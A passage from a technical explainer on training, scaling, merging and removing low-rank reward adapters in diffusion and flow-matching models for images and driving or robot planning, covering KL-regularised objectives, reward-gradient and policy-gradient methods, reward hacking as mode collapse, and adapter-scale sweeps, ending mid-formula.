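# Low-rank reward adapters in diffusion policies: training, scaling, mixing and removing them

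## Diffusion policies, rewards and low-rank adapters

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image, a planned path or a robot's movements by removing the noise in small steps. Developers first train it to imitate many examples, which produces the base model. Many then train it further to produce outputs that score well on a reward function, a program that gives each output a number for a quality such as how attractive a picture is, how well it fits its caption or how smoothly a car could follow a path. This second stage can keep the original weights fixed and train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to the network's weight matrices. An adapter trained for this purpose is a reward adapter.

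While the adapter is kept in its own file, an engineer can easily switch it off, scale it up or down, or average it with an adapter trained on another reward. This is harder once someone has merged the adapter into the model's weights, combined it with other adapters or trained the model further. Whether the reward can then be removed depends on what "removing" it means.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

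Generation starts from an array of Gaussian noise. At each step, the network takes the current noisy array xₜ, the step number and a condition such as a text prompt, and predicts a slightly cleaner array. The sampler (the procedure that runs the steps) draws the next array, xₜ₋₁, from a bell curve centred on that prediction, with a spread that depends only on the step. The last step produces the finished output, x₀. In Stable Diffusion, the open image generator behind much of this research, x₀ is a compressed picture that a decoder expands into pixels.

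Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make rewarded choices more probable, requires the probability of each choice. For a finished image, this probability cannot practically be computed, because a diffusion model could have produced the same image through countless sequences of noisy steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate choice. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current array. The action is the next array, which becomes the current array in the next state. The policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the network's bell curve for that step, and its probabilities are easy to compute exactly. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where the reward function scores the finished output. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues,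 2023) independently developed the same scheme.

Any model viewed this way is a diffusion policy in the broad sense. The same view applies to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and use a network to predict a velocity that carries noise towards an output. In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) treat that velocity as the action and leave the rest of the scheme unchanged.

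In this scheme, x₀ does not have to be a picture. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, work with a driving planner that outputs 80 points on the road, ten for each of the next eight seconds, each a pair of coordinates. Their reward has terms for forward progress, keeping to the route, comfort and safety. A program computes it from the map and the planned path, without a recording of a human driver, so the plan, like a generated image, can be scored as soon as it is produced, before any car moves.

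In robotics, "diffusion policy" usually means, more narrowly, a diffusion model that outputs robot actions. The name comes from the system in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which was built to imitate human demonstrations. The model is conditioned on recent camera images and produces a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out part of the sequence, then replans from new images. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but ran only 10 on the robot, which cut the delay to a tenth of a second.

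A single output therefore does not complete the task. *DIA* (2026) describes a full chain of denoising decisions within each step of the environment, with the reward arriving when the robot executes the finished action. The environment then moves to a new state, and denoising begins again from fresh noise. A task with 50 replannings and 10 denoising steps each is a chain of 500 decisions, and an early mistake changes what the camera records for the rest of the task.

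### The reward objective and its solution

If the reward is the only objective, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring output for each prompt. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, saw something close to this when they trained Stable Diffusion to maximize an aesthetic score. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring ones. This is reward hacking, in which outputs score highly without having the quality the reward was meant to measure.

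The common remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its base. Write p for the distribution of outputs from the base model and q for the distribution from the trained one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average, over outputs of the trained model, of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model favours outputs that the base model would seldom produce. Training then aims to maximise

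E[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p),

where r is the reward, the average runs over outputs of the trained model, and β is the KL weight. The best possible q has a closed form:

q⋆(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The distribution q⋆ multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the KL weight, and the constant Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), for example, gives a two-line proof. Substituting the definition of q⋆ turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q⋆). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q equals q⋆.

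Suppose a base model produces two kinds of picture equally often, and the reward is 1 for one kind and 0 for the other. In the ideal solution, a KL weight of 10 raises the rewarded kind from 50% to about 52% of outputs, a weight of 1 raises it to 73%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to above 99.99%. In principle, this solution only reweights what the base model already produces. Two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative odds, however small the KL weight, and an output that the base model never produces still has zero probability.

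In practice, reward training only approximates this ideal. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) explains that we can't sample from q⋆ directly because Z is an integral over all possible images, and because a diffusion model can produce samples from p but offers no explicit way to evaluate p for a given image. Without a way to evaluate p, we can't compute the KL divergence between finished images either, so Fan and colleagues replaced it with the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which is always at least as large.

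Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Adjoint Matching* that substituting a stepwise penalty generally leads to a distribution other than q⋆. The stepwise objective doesn't change the distribution of starting noise, so the reward can only shift probability among the outputs that a given start can reach. If the sampler adds no fresh noise after the start, each start leads to exactly one output and the optimum is the unchanged base model. They fix this with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which makes the finished output statistically independent of the starting noise. *WTF?!* (2026) restates this condition for reaching q⋆ exactly.

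The basic objectives of Black and colleagues and of Clark and colleagues contain only the reward, with no KL term, so the formula for q⋆ does not describe their target. A downloaded reward adapter may therefore encode only an approximation of the base distribution reweighted by its reward, and how close the approximation is can't be determined from the file alone.

### Where the reward goes after training

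During training, the model generates outputs, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the weights. The trained model runs without the reward function. It uses the same denoising loop as the base model, with slightly different weights, and *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a fine-tuned model needs no additional computation during sampling.

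Guidance works the other way round. It leaves the base model untouched and consults a reward function, or a classifier that stands in for one, while denoising is under way. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives what perfect guidance would have to supply. A denoising step follows a direction, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy array. To sample from q⋆ one adds to the base model's direction a correction, the gradient of

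log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ],

where the average runs over all the finished outputs that the current noisy array might turn into. Practical guidance methods estimate this correction anew for every picture. Reward training pays once, in advance, for weights that produce some approximation of it unaided.

Cheng and colleagues point out, however, that a model trained this way is fixed to one reward and one KL weight, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adds that each new model, reward or version needs its own training run. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial, argues that post-training can also lose information when it turns reward feedback into data, whereas guidance uses the feedback directly.

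To remove an objective applied through guidance, one stops calling the reward function. Reward training builds the objective into the weights, so removing it means changing them. It therefore matters a good deal where in the weights training made its change.

### The low-rank adapter

A weight matrix W₀ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. Working on language models, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *LoRA* that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix itself. They froze W₀ and trained two thin matrices, A with r rows and 1,000 columns, and B with 1,000 rows and r columns. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. The number r, called the rank, limits the update to r independent directions.

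At rank 8, A and B hold 8,000 numbers each, so developers train 16,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000, or 1.6% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count for a matrix with n inputs and m outputs as r(n + m) instead of n × m, where r is the rank. The reduction across a whole model can be far greater, because developers usually adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for one adapted version of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

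With its two scaling factors written out, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + s(α/r)BA.

The developer chooses the constant α before training, and every training step applies the factor α/r, so A and B take on values that suit it. Hu and colleagues introduced the factor so that changing the rank r would require less retuning of other settings. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), which adapts a released driving planner, uses r = 8 and α = 16, so its factor is 2 and should stay 2 whenever the adapter is used.

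The adapter scale s is 1 during training, and the user can change it afterwards. Setting s to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the trained model, and values in between give a weaker version of the change. It is easy to confuse s with the factor set by α, because both multiply the product BA. For example, loading the planner's adapter with α mistakenly set to 8 has the same effect as setting s to 0.5. The scale applies to BA as a whole, since multiplying A and B each by s would scale the update by s².

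Papers use the same symbols for different quantities. α is LoRA's training constant in Hu and colleagues, the KL weight in Cheng and colleagues, and the adapter scale in Clark and colleagues. Lu's β is one divided by the KL weight. Throughout, α means LoRA's training constant, β the KL weight and s the adapter scale.

Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the base model. If the developer freezes everything else, any difference between the trained model and the base is in A and B. If the developer also trains an ordinary layer, switching the adapter off no longer restores the base. *Learning to Explain While Planning* places adapters on twelve linear layers and freezes all the planner's original parameters. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a rank-16 adapter on only the branch of a driving model that produces actions.

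### Three standards of removability

"The reward can be removed" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

*Weight recovery* means that the base weights return to their original values. To test for it, one subtracts the recovered matrices from the originals and checks that every entry is zero. This requires a copy of the originals, or at least a reliable fingerprint of them.

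*Behaviour recovery* means that the model again produces what the base model would have produced. One can check it by running both models from the same prompts and starting noise, or by comparing reward scores and variety over many outputs. Weight recovery guarantees behaviour recovery if the sampler and its settings are the same and generation starts afresh. Behaviour recovery does not guarantee weight recovery, because two models with different weights may agree on every prompt in a test and differ on the next one.

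The condition about starting afresh is easy to overlook. Clark and colleagues switched off their adapter partway through the denoising chain, so the remaining steps used exactly the base weights, but the adapter had already shaped the half-finished picture. The same problem arises on a larger scale if an operator switches off a reward adapter in the middle of a robot's task, because the base policy takes over with the arm wherever the adapted policy left it.

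*Selective removal* means removing one trained objective from a model that has several, while leaving the others unchanged. The test is to measure every objective before and after the removal. Returning to the base model fails this test if training also added something worth keeping. For example, if a developer has trained an image generator for both attractiveness and fidelity to the prompt, and wants to drop only the attractiveness, restoring the base weights exactly also removes the improvement in fidelity.

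An adapter kept separate meets the standards of weight and behaviour recovery by construction. Training never changes W₀, so setting s to 0 leaves every adapted layer with its original weights.

Merging an adapter means storing the sum W₀ + (α/r)BA as a single matrix, which avoids the extra computation of running the adapter separately. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W₀. This requires keeping A and B and knowing the scale at which they were added, because the merged matrix doesn't show which part came from the reward. Even then, rounding during addition and storage may prevent the result from matching W₀ exactly.

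Stacking adapters, which means having several active at once, makes it possible to remove one and keep the rest. The planner of Li and colleagues has one shared adapter and four regional ones, and it runs the shared adapter together with one regional adapter at a time. They list independent updates and rollbacks for each region as an advantage of the design. Removing one regional adapter leaves the weights of the others unchanged. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so one adapter's effect may depend on which others are active, and removing the shared adapter could change what a regional one does.

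Removing a reward adapter is even harder if a developer has continued training the model while the adapter was active, because the new changes are fitted to a model that contains it. Subtracting the adapter afterwards leaves the base weights plus those later changes, a combination that has never been trained and may not have been tested.

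## Training a reward into an adapter

Switching off a reward adapter removes everything that training put into its matrices A and B, which may be more than the developer intended. What training puts there depends partly on how the method uses the score to update them. Some methods follow the reward's gradient back through the sampler. Others raise the probability of the denoising steps that led to high-scoring outputs, or apply the ordinary diffusion training loss to the model's own outputs, weighted by score. The developer also has to choose the adapter's rank, the layers it attaches to and the KL weight.

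### Following the reward's gradient

Many reward functions are neural networks, so a program can calculate how the score would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, continues this calculation from the pixels back through the denoising steps to the adapter. It therefore works only with differentiable rewards, meaning those that have a usable gradient. In the variant DRaFT-K, the calculation covers only the last K steps. With 50 denoising steps and K set to 5, one update goes like this:

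1. Draw a prompt and an array of starting noise.
2. Run the first 45 steps with the adapter switched on, without recording the operations.
3. Run the last five steps, recording every operation, and decode the result into an image.
4. Score the image, then apply the chain rule backwards through the decoder and the five recorded steps. This gives the gradient of the score with respect to A and B. The frozen weights take part in the calculation but do not change.
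5. Move A and B a small distance in the direction that raises the score.

Because B starts at zero and is a factor in the gradient for A, only B responds to the reward in the first update. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the last step, but the text describes gradient ascent.)

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion takes about a terabyte of memory. Training adapters instead of the full weights halved this, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduced it further to 15 gigabytes.

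Clark and colleagues also got worse results from the longer calculation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates on HPSv2, a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of generated images. On the test prompts, the base model scored 0.270. Backpropagating through all 50 steps raised this to 0.303, ten steps to 0.343, five to 0.350 and one to 0.347. The gradients exploded as the number of steps, K, grew, and beyond K = 30 they were almost at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. A variant called DRaFT-LV scored best, at 0.354. It sets K to 1, then twice adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it and scores the result again. Summing the gradients gives a steadier estimate and takes about 10% more computation.

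An adapter trained by backpropagating through only the last sampling step still affects every step, because the same matrices A and B are used throughout. When Clark and colleagues turned the adapter on only near the end of sampling, it needed at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

Others doubt that the last few steps provide enough signal. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched their adapter off for different stretches of the chain and found that early steps mostly affect what is in the picture and late steps its fine detail. Their method, AlignProp, draws K, the number of steps it backpropagates through, at random between 0 and 50. In *ShortFT*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that truncating the gradient leaves the early steps without direct supervision. They replace stretches of the chain with jumps by a four-step model, so the chain is short enough to carry the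 full gradient. ShortFT also trains separate adapters for different parts of the chain, so removing its reward means switching off all of them.

### Learning from scores alone

Some rewards have no usable gradient, but a policy gradient can still train on them because it needs only the reward's value. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the detector finds three, the counting reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

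DDPO (Black et al.) and DPOK (Fan et al.) raise the probability of the denoising choices that led to high scores. Flow-matching models usually add no noise after the start, so they have no random choices to adjust. Liu et al. therefore add noise at each step and correct the velocity to keep the distribution at every noise level the same. They generate a group of images for each prompt, subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the steps that produced above-average images more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the change per update. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, and accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%.

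DiffusionNFT, introduced by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, does not need the probabilities of individual steps either. The model generates a group of images with any sampler, and the method converts each raw score into a grade g between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. Training then takes a finished image x₀, mixes it with fresh noise ε to make xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and computes the velocity v = ε − x₀ that ordinary flow-matching training would teach. With the method's strength setting at 1, the loss is

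g · ‖v_new − v‖² + (1 − g) · ‖(2v_old − v_new) − v‖²,

where v_new is the prediction of the model in training and v_old that of the copy that generated the image. For a single image, the loss is smallest when

v_new = v_old + (2g − 1)(v − v_old).

Suppose v_old is 0.2 and v is 0.6 in one coordinate. A good image with a grade of 0.75 moves the target to 0.4, a poor one with a grade of 0.25 moves it to 0, and an average one leaves it at 0.2. The gradient passes through the network once, at one noise level, into A and B. After each round, the copy that generates images moves partway towards the trained model.

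Without the second term, which pushes the model away from poor images, rewards collapsed almost at once. With it, Zheng and colleagues reached a GenEval score of 0.98 within 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, their method was 3 to 25 times faster.

The newer methods can use more kinds of reward, but they were compared with Flow-GRPO, which also learns from scores alone. Their advantage over it doesn't show that they beat methods that use the reward's gradient, where one exists. In 2023 Clark and colleagues used that gradient to maximise an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

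*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these methods solve the same regression problem. The target is the base model's denoising direction plus an estimate of the correction that perfect guidance would supply. Gradient methods estimate this correction by differentiating the reward. Policy gradients estimate it from reward scores, using Stein's identity: for Gaussian noise ε, the average of f(x + σε) · ε equals σ times the average gradient of f. If we nudge an array at random many times and average the nudges, each weighted by the score it produces, the result is approximately proportional to the average gradient.

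The gradient methods in this analysis score a one-step guess at the finished image, which gives steady but biased estimates, especially while the array is still mostly noise. Policy gradients that score finished images are right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not reduce exactly to the same formula. In this account, the correction that training has stored in an adapter is the difference between the network's outputs with the adapter on and off.

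### Rank, layers and the frozen reference

Published settings vary, and newer or larger base models have not consistently come with higher ranks.

| Source | Base model | Training signal | Rank | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, small runs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reward gradient | 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Clark and colleagues, large runs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reward gradient | 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
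| Guo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Reward gradient | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Regression on scored images | 32 | – |

Zheng and colleagues set α to 64, so the factor α/r is 2. Clark and colleagues adapted the feedforward and cross-attention layers of the denoising network. They did not adapt the text encoder or the image decoder, because doing so had not helped in early tests. Prabhudesai and colleagues adapted every linear layer of the denoising network but still trained only 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million. Clark and colleagues converted the frozen weights to a 16-bit format to save memory, as did Guo and colleagues, so both groups fitted their adapters to a rounded copy of the released base model.

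Training often also needs the base model's predictions, for instance to compute a KL penalty. Full fine-tuning requires a second copy of the network for this, but a developer training an adapter can switch it off and run the same network again. Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at rank 32 and α = 64. The network has 2.5 billion parameters, so a second copy at 16 bits each would take about 5 gigabytes. Their training code relies throughout on getting the base model back by switching the adapter off, which is also why a separate adapter can be removed.

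Switching off an adapter restores the base model's weights, but not necessarily all of its usual settings. Developers usually run Stable Diffusion with classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Zheng and colleagues trained their adapter without it. Their base model scored 0.63 on GenEval with guidance and 0.24 without. The adapter had learned to compensate for much of the missing guidance, so switching it off without turning guidance on returns the model to 0.24.

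### How strongly to hold the model to its base

For a flow-matching model, the KL divergence at each denoising step equals the squared difference between the adapted and base velocities, multiplied by a constant that depends on the step. Liu and colleagues tuned the KL weight to keep the total divergence small and nearly constant. When they trained on PickScore, another model of human preference, without the KL penalty, image quality held up but variety collapsed. With the penalty, training took longer but reached the same reward and preserved variety. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a KL weight of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking in a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 image generator trained on several rewards. It also improved the final score on GenEval2, a test of image composition.

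Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, argue instead that the penalty limits optimisation and lowers performance. Some of this disagreement may come from different settings. KL weights are also hard to compare across papers because only the ratio r/β matters in the formula for q⋆. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by ten.

DiffusionNFT's basic loss contains no penalty for distance from the base model. Li, Zhao and Zhao show that each round of DiffusionNFT and related methods approximately maximises reward minus a penalty for distance from the copy that generated the images. That copy changes between rounds, so the changes permitted in each round add up. Suppose the penalty is a KL divergence with weight γ and every round reaches its ideal solution exactly. One round multiplies the base distribution by exp(r/γ), and n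 rounds multiply it by exp(nr/γ), which is equivalent to a single round with a KL weight of γ/n. After 100 rounds, a weight of 10 has the same effect as a single round with a weight of 0.1. In the earlier example of two equally common kinds of picture, the model would produce the rewarded kind 52% of the time after one round and almost always after 100.

Fixing the starting point of the regression at the base model did not solve the problem in the DiffusionRFT experiments. With ordinary update sizes, the training reward stalled below 0.25. Two runs with much larger updates peaked at 0.977 and 0.961 and then fell to zero. DiffusionRFT itself keeps the moving copy, gives the worst images in each group a weight of exactly zero, and subtracts a baseline from the weights that is chosen to reduce noise. It reached 0.983 and stayed stable. These results come mainly from GenEval with one random seed.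 They concern the starting point of a regression target, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who reached 95% with a separate KL penalty towards the base.

### What else the adapter learns

Without a penalty, the objective rewards losing variety. Suppose one image scores 7.4 and another 7.3. A model that produces each half the time averages 7.35, and it can raise that average by producing the first more often, until it produces nothing else. The same holds for any number of images, since an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.1 changes the optimum in this example to a 73:27 split in favor of the first image.

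This argument concerns the optimum, and a developer can stop training well before the model reaches it. But Prabhudesai and colleagues found that with the gradient running through the whole chain, their model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes over the training data. A model can even maximise some rewards this way. For example, the aesthetic predictor that Clark and colleagues used takes only the image as input, so the same image scores highest for every prompt.

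Low rank does not prevent collapse. It doesn't limit the size of the update, since multiplying BA by a thousand leaves its rank the same, and making all outputs alike doesn't seem to require many directions. The images in Clark and colleagues' aesthetic runs collapsed at rank 8, and AlignProp's model collapsed with only a thousandth of its parameters being trained. Weight decay limits the size of the update by pulling A and B towards zero during training, but Clark and colleagues used it and still saw collapse. Their work doesn't show whether a higher rank makes collapse worse, because their rank-32 runs also had more prompts and more updates.

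Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training did not stop the collapse. Adding a bonus to the reward for differences between images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and a large bonus could make the images overly stylised. Scaling down the trained adapter reduced overfitting more than a KL penalty or early stopping did.

An adapter can also learn biases that are harder to notice than collapse. Clark and colleagues trained one on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the adapted model almost always drew what the prompt described, while the base model did so less than half the time. But the adapted model also added rich detail when a prompt asked for a simple drawing.

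Much of what an adapter learns may be specific to its reward function. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, but training on PickScore, which also predicts human preferences, raised it by only 0.018. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people whose choices trained the reward models. Still, a rising score on the training reward is weak evidence that people would prefer the pictures.

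Human judges found such problems in newer models too. Liu and colleagues reported very little reward hacking, based on four automatic quality measures that barely changed. But when Mao and colleagues asked people to compare Flow-GRPO's images with its base model's, people judged the images to be lower in quality after training on PickScore, and lower in both quality and aesthetic appeal after training on text rendering. I give the human comparison more weight, since automatic measures can miss the same flaws as the reward. Training can also weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the Flow-GRPO model trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, below the base model's 0.63. Their own model, trained on five rewards including GenEval, scored 0.94.

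Clark and colleagues also caused the problem deliberately, by rewarding Stable Diffusion when an image classifier labelled its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The trained model mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures, because the adapter had learned the classifier's strong bias towards texture.

An adapter therefore learns the reward function's flaws along with the behavior it was meant to reward, and the weight update BA does not separate the two. A developer who keeps the multi-reward adapter for the raccoons it produces also keeps the unwanted detail, and switching the adapter off removes both.

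## Setting the strength of the reward by scaling the adapter

If an adapter has learned its reward too well, a developer can weaken the whole update without retraining by setting the adapter scale s between 0 and 1. The developer can undo this at any time. But training produced only the models at s = 0 and s = 1, so the developer has to measure how much reward each intermediate scale preserves and how much variety it restores.

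### How to sweep the scale

A sweep of the scale compares images generated at several values of s, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the same prompts, starting noise and sampler each time. If the sampler changes along with s, their effects can't be told apart. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) compares reward-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without fresh noise during sampling, and most of the best trade-offs between quality and variety came from sampling with noise.

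Classifier-free guidance causes a similar problem. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) ran its base models with guidance and its reward-trained models without it, because each did best that way. A single guidance setting would have handicapped one end of the sweep, so it is worth running the sweep both with and without guidance.

The scale must multiply the product BA, not A and B separately. Clark and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both describe multiplying "the LoRA parameters" by a number below 1, which a programmer could easily take to mean scaling both matrices. Halving both would leave 25% of the update instead of 50%. At 0.75, which both groups used for some of their sample images, the same mistake would leave 56% instead of 75%.

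The main plot shows reward against diversity, with one point for each scale. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured diversity on 40 complex prompts, with 50 images for each. They compared the images with the base model's in several ways:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and the spread of image features in two sets. It is zero when both match.
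- Recall is the share of the base model's range of images that the adapted model still covers.
- Spectral distance compares only how widely the features spread, and ignores any shift in their average.

The last measure is useful because a reward adapter is supposed to change the style. If every picture becomes more colourful but poses and backgrounds stay as varied as before, FID gets worse but spectral distance may hardly change. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025), which trains rank-8 adapters on Stable Diffusion 3, separates style from variety differently, by reporting the variety among a model's own images separately from their FID to the base model's images for the same prompt.

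Prompt fidelity should be plotted separately. A common measure is the CLIP score, which uses a neural network to rate how well an image matches a text. Jena and colleagues found that their reward-trained models consistently had lower CLIP scores than the base model, so turning the adapter down may improve fidelity as well as variety. Scoring the images with a second reward model that wasn't used in training helps show whether the improvement extends beyond the training reward.

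### Scaling against KL penalties and early stopping

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and scored the images with a second reward, PickScore. They compared three remedies for overfitting: scaling down the finished adapter, going back to earlier checkpoints from the same run, and training several separate models with different KL weights. Scaling the adapter gave the best PickScore for a given HPSv2 score.

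This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the test would not reveal a flaw they share. The KL penalty was also a weak baseline, since Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step. The test also did not measure variety, only whether one reward carried over to another.

Guo and colleagues later repeated the scaling with ShortFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their images change smoothly from the base model's style to the trained one, but they reported no measurements of this change.

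### When scaling is equivalent to a penalty

To explain why scaling should work, Jena and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, scaling down an adapter gives the same weights as training it with an extra penalty on distance from the base weights.

Write θ₀ for the base weights, θ₁ for the trained weights and f for the training loss, which is the average reward with its sign reversed. Suppose training has reached a minimum of f. Close to it, f is approximately a bowl:

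f(θ) ≈ f(θ₁) + ½(θ − θ₁)ᵀH(θ − θ₁),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Now add the penalty

(a/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀),

which grows with distance from the base weights. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so

H(θ − θ₁) + aH(θ − θ₀) = 0,

which gives

θ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀)/(1 + a).

The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the adapter's update, so this is the base model plus the adapter at scale s = 1/(1 + a), where a is the penalty weight. Scales of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to penalty weights of 1/3, 1 and 3.

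The lemma calls this an L2 penalty, which normally means the plain squared distance between the weights. The proof instead weights the distance by H, so changes count for more in directions where the reward is more sensitive. A plain squared-distance penalty with weight λ would keep a fraction h/(h + λ) of the update in a direction with curvature h. With λ = 1, it would keep 90% where the curvature is 9 and only 50% where it is 1. It would mostly discard changes that hardly affect the reward, which may include some of the adapter's side effects. Scaling the adapter shrinks wanted and unwanted changes by the same factor.

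The bowl assumption also has to hold far from the minimum, since a scale of 0.5 is halfway back to the base model. The sweep tests this. If the bowl shape holds all the way to the base model, the loss of reward is proportional to (1 − s)², so the model keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − s)² of the reward it gained in training. It keeps 94% at a scale of 0.75, 75% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.25. An adapter whose measured rewards are far from these figures does not satisfy the lemma, though scaling it may still be useful.

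It is harder to believe that training has reached a minimum. Without a penalty, the minimum is a collapsed model, and developers try to stop well before reaching it. Jena and colleagues themselves trained for a fixed four hours at a constant learning rate. If a gradient g remains when training stops, and H can be inverted, the penalised optimum becomes

θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀ − H⁻¹g)/(1 + a).

The extra term, −H⁻¹g, is the step that training still had to take to reach the minimum. It generally points in a different direction from the adapter, so changing s can't supply it. An unfinished run may also be visible in the sweep. If training had finished, the bowl's lowest point would be at exactly s = 1, so a training reward that is still rising just above s = 1 means training was unfinished.

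The lemma is best read as explaining why modest scaling tends to reduce the reward only slightly, because reward falls slowly at first when moving back from a peak.

### Why the scale is not a reward coefficient

It is tempting to read s = 0.5 as "half the reward". A small example shows how wrong this can be. Suppose a model outputs numbers from a bell curve with spread 1, and training can only move its centre, μ. The base model has μ = 0, and the reward for an output x is −(x − 1)²/2, so outputs near 1 score best. With KL weight a, training maximises

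−(μ − 1)²/2 − aμ²/2

up to a constant, and the best centre is μ = 1/(1 + a). The adapter in this example is simply the distance the centre has moved, so scaling the adapter multiplies μ by s.

| Setting | Centre μ | KL weight that gives the same μ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with KL weight 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| Trained again with half the reward | 0.833 | 0.2 |
| Original adapter at scale 0.5 | 0.455 | 1.2 |

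Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the KL weight. Either change barely moves the centre, because training had already taken the model most of the way to its target. Halving the adapter undoes half the movement that training produced. Training would need a KL weight twelve times as large to give the same result.

Scaling the adapter by a given factor also doesn't correspond to scaling the reward by any fixed factor. In this example, an adapter trained with KL weight a and run at scale s matches one trained with KL weight (1 + a)/s − 1 and run at full scale. If a is 10, halving the adapter is equivalent to using a KL weight of 21, close to the 20 that results from halving the reward. The two controls have nearly the same effect when training has hardly changed the model, but their effects differ when it has changed the model a lot, which is when people most want to turn an adapter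 down.

Changing the reward's coefficient for real means training again. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* does this, with the reward multiplied by 1, 10, about 32 and 100 in different runs. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) varies the reward factor for its own method but the adapter scale for DRaFT. One can fairly compare the resulting curves, but equal settings on the two do not correspond. (Mixing the predictions of the base and trained models comes closer to changing the KL weight after training.)

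### Annealed Importance Guidance

Scaling weakens the adapter equally at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the early steps choose among very different pictures and the late steps add detail to the one chosen. They propose Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which starts with the base model and gradually hands over to the trained one. At each step it averages the two models' denoising directions, giving the base model the weight

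γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)ᵖ,

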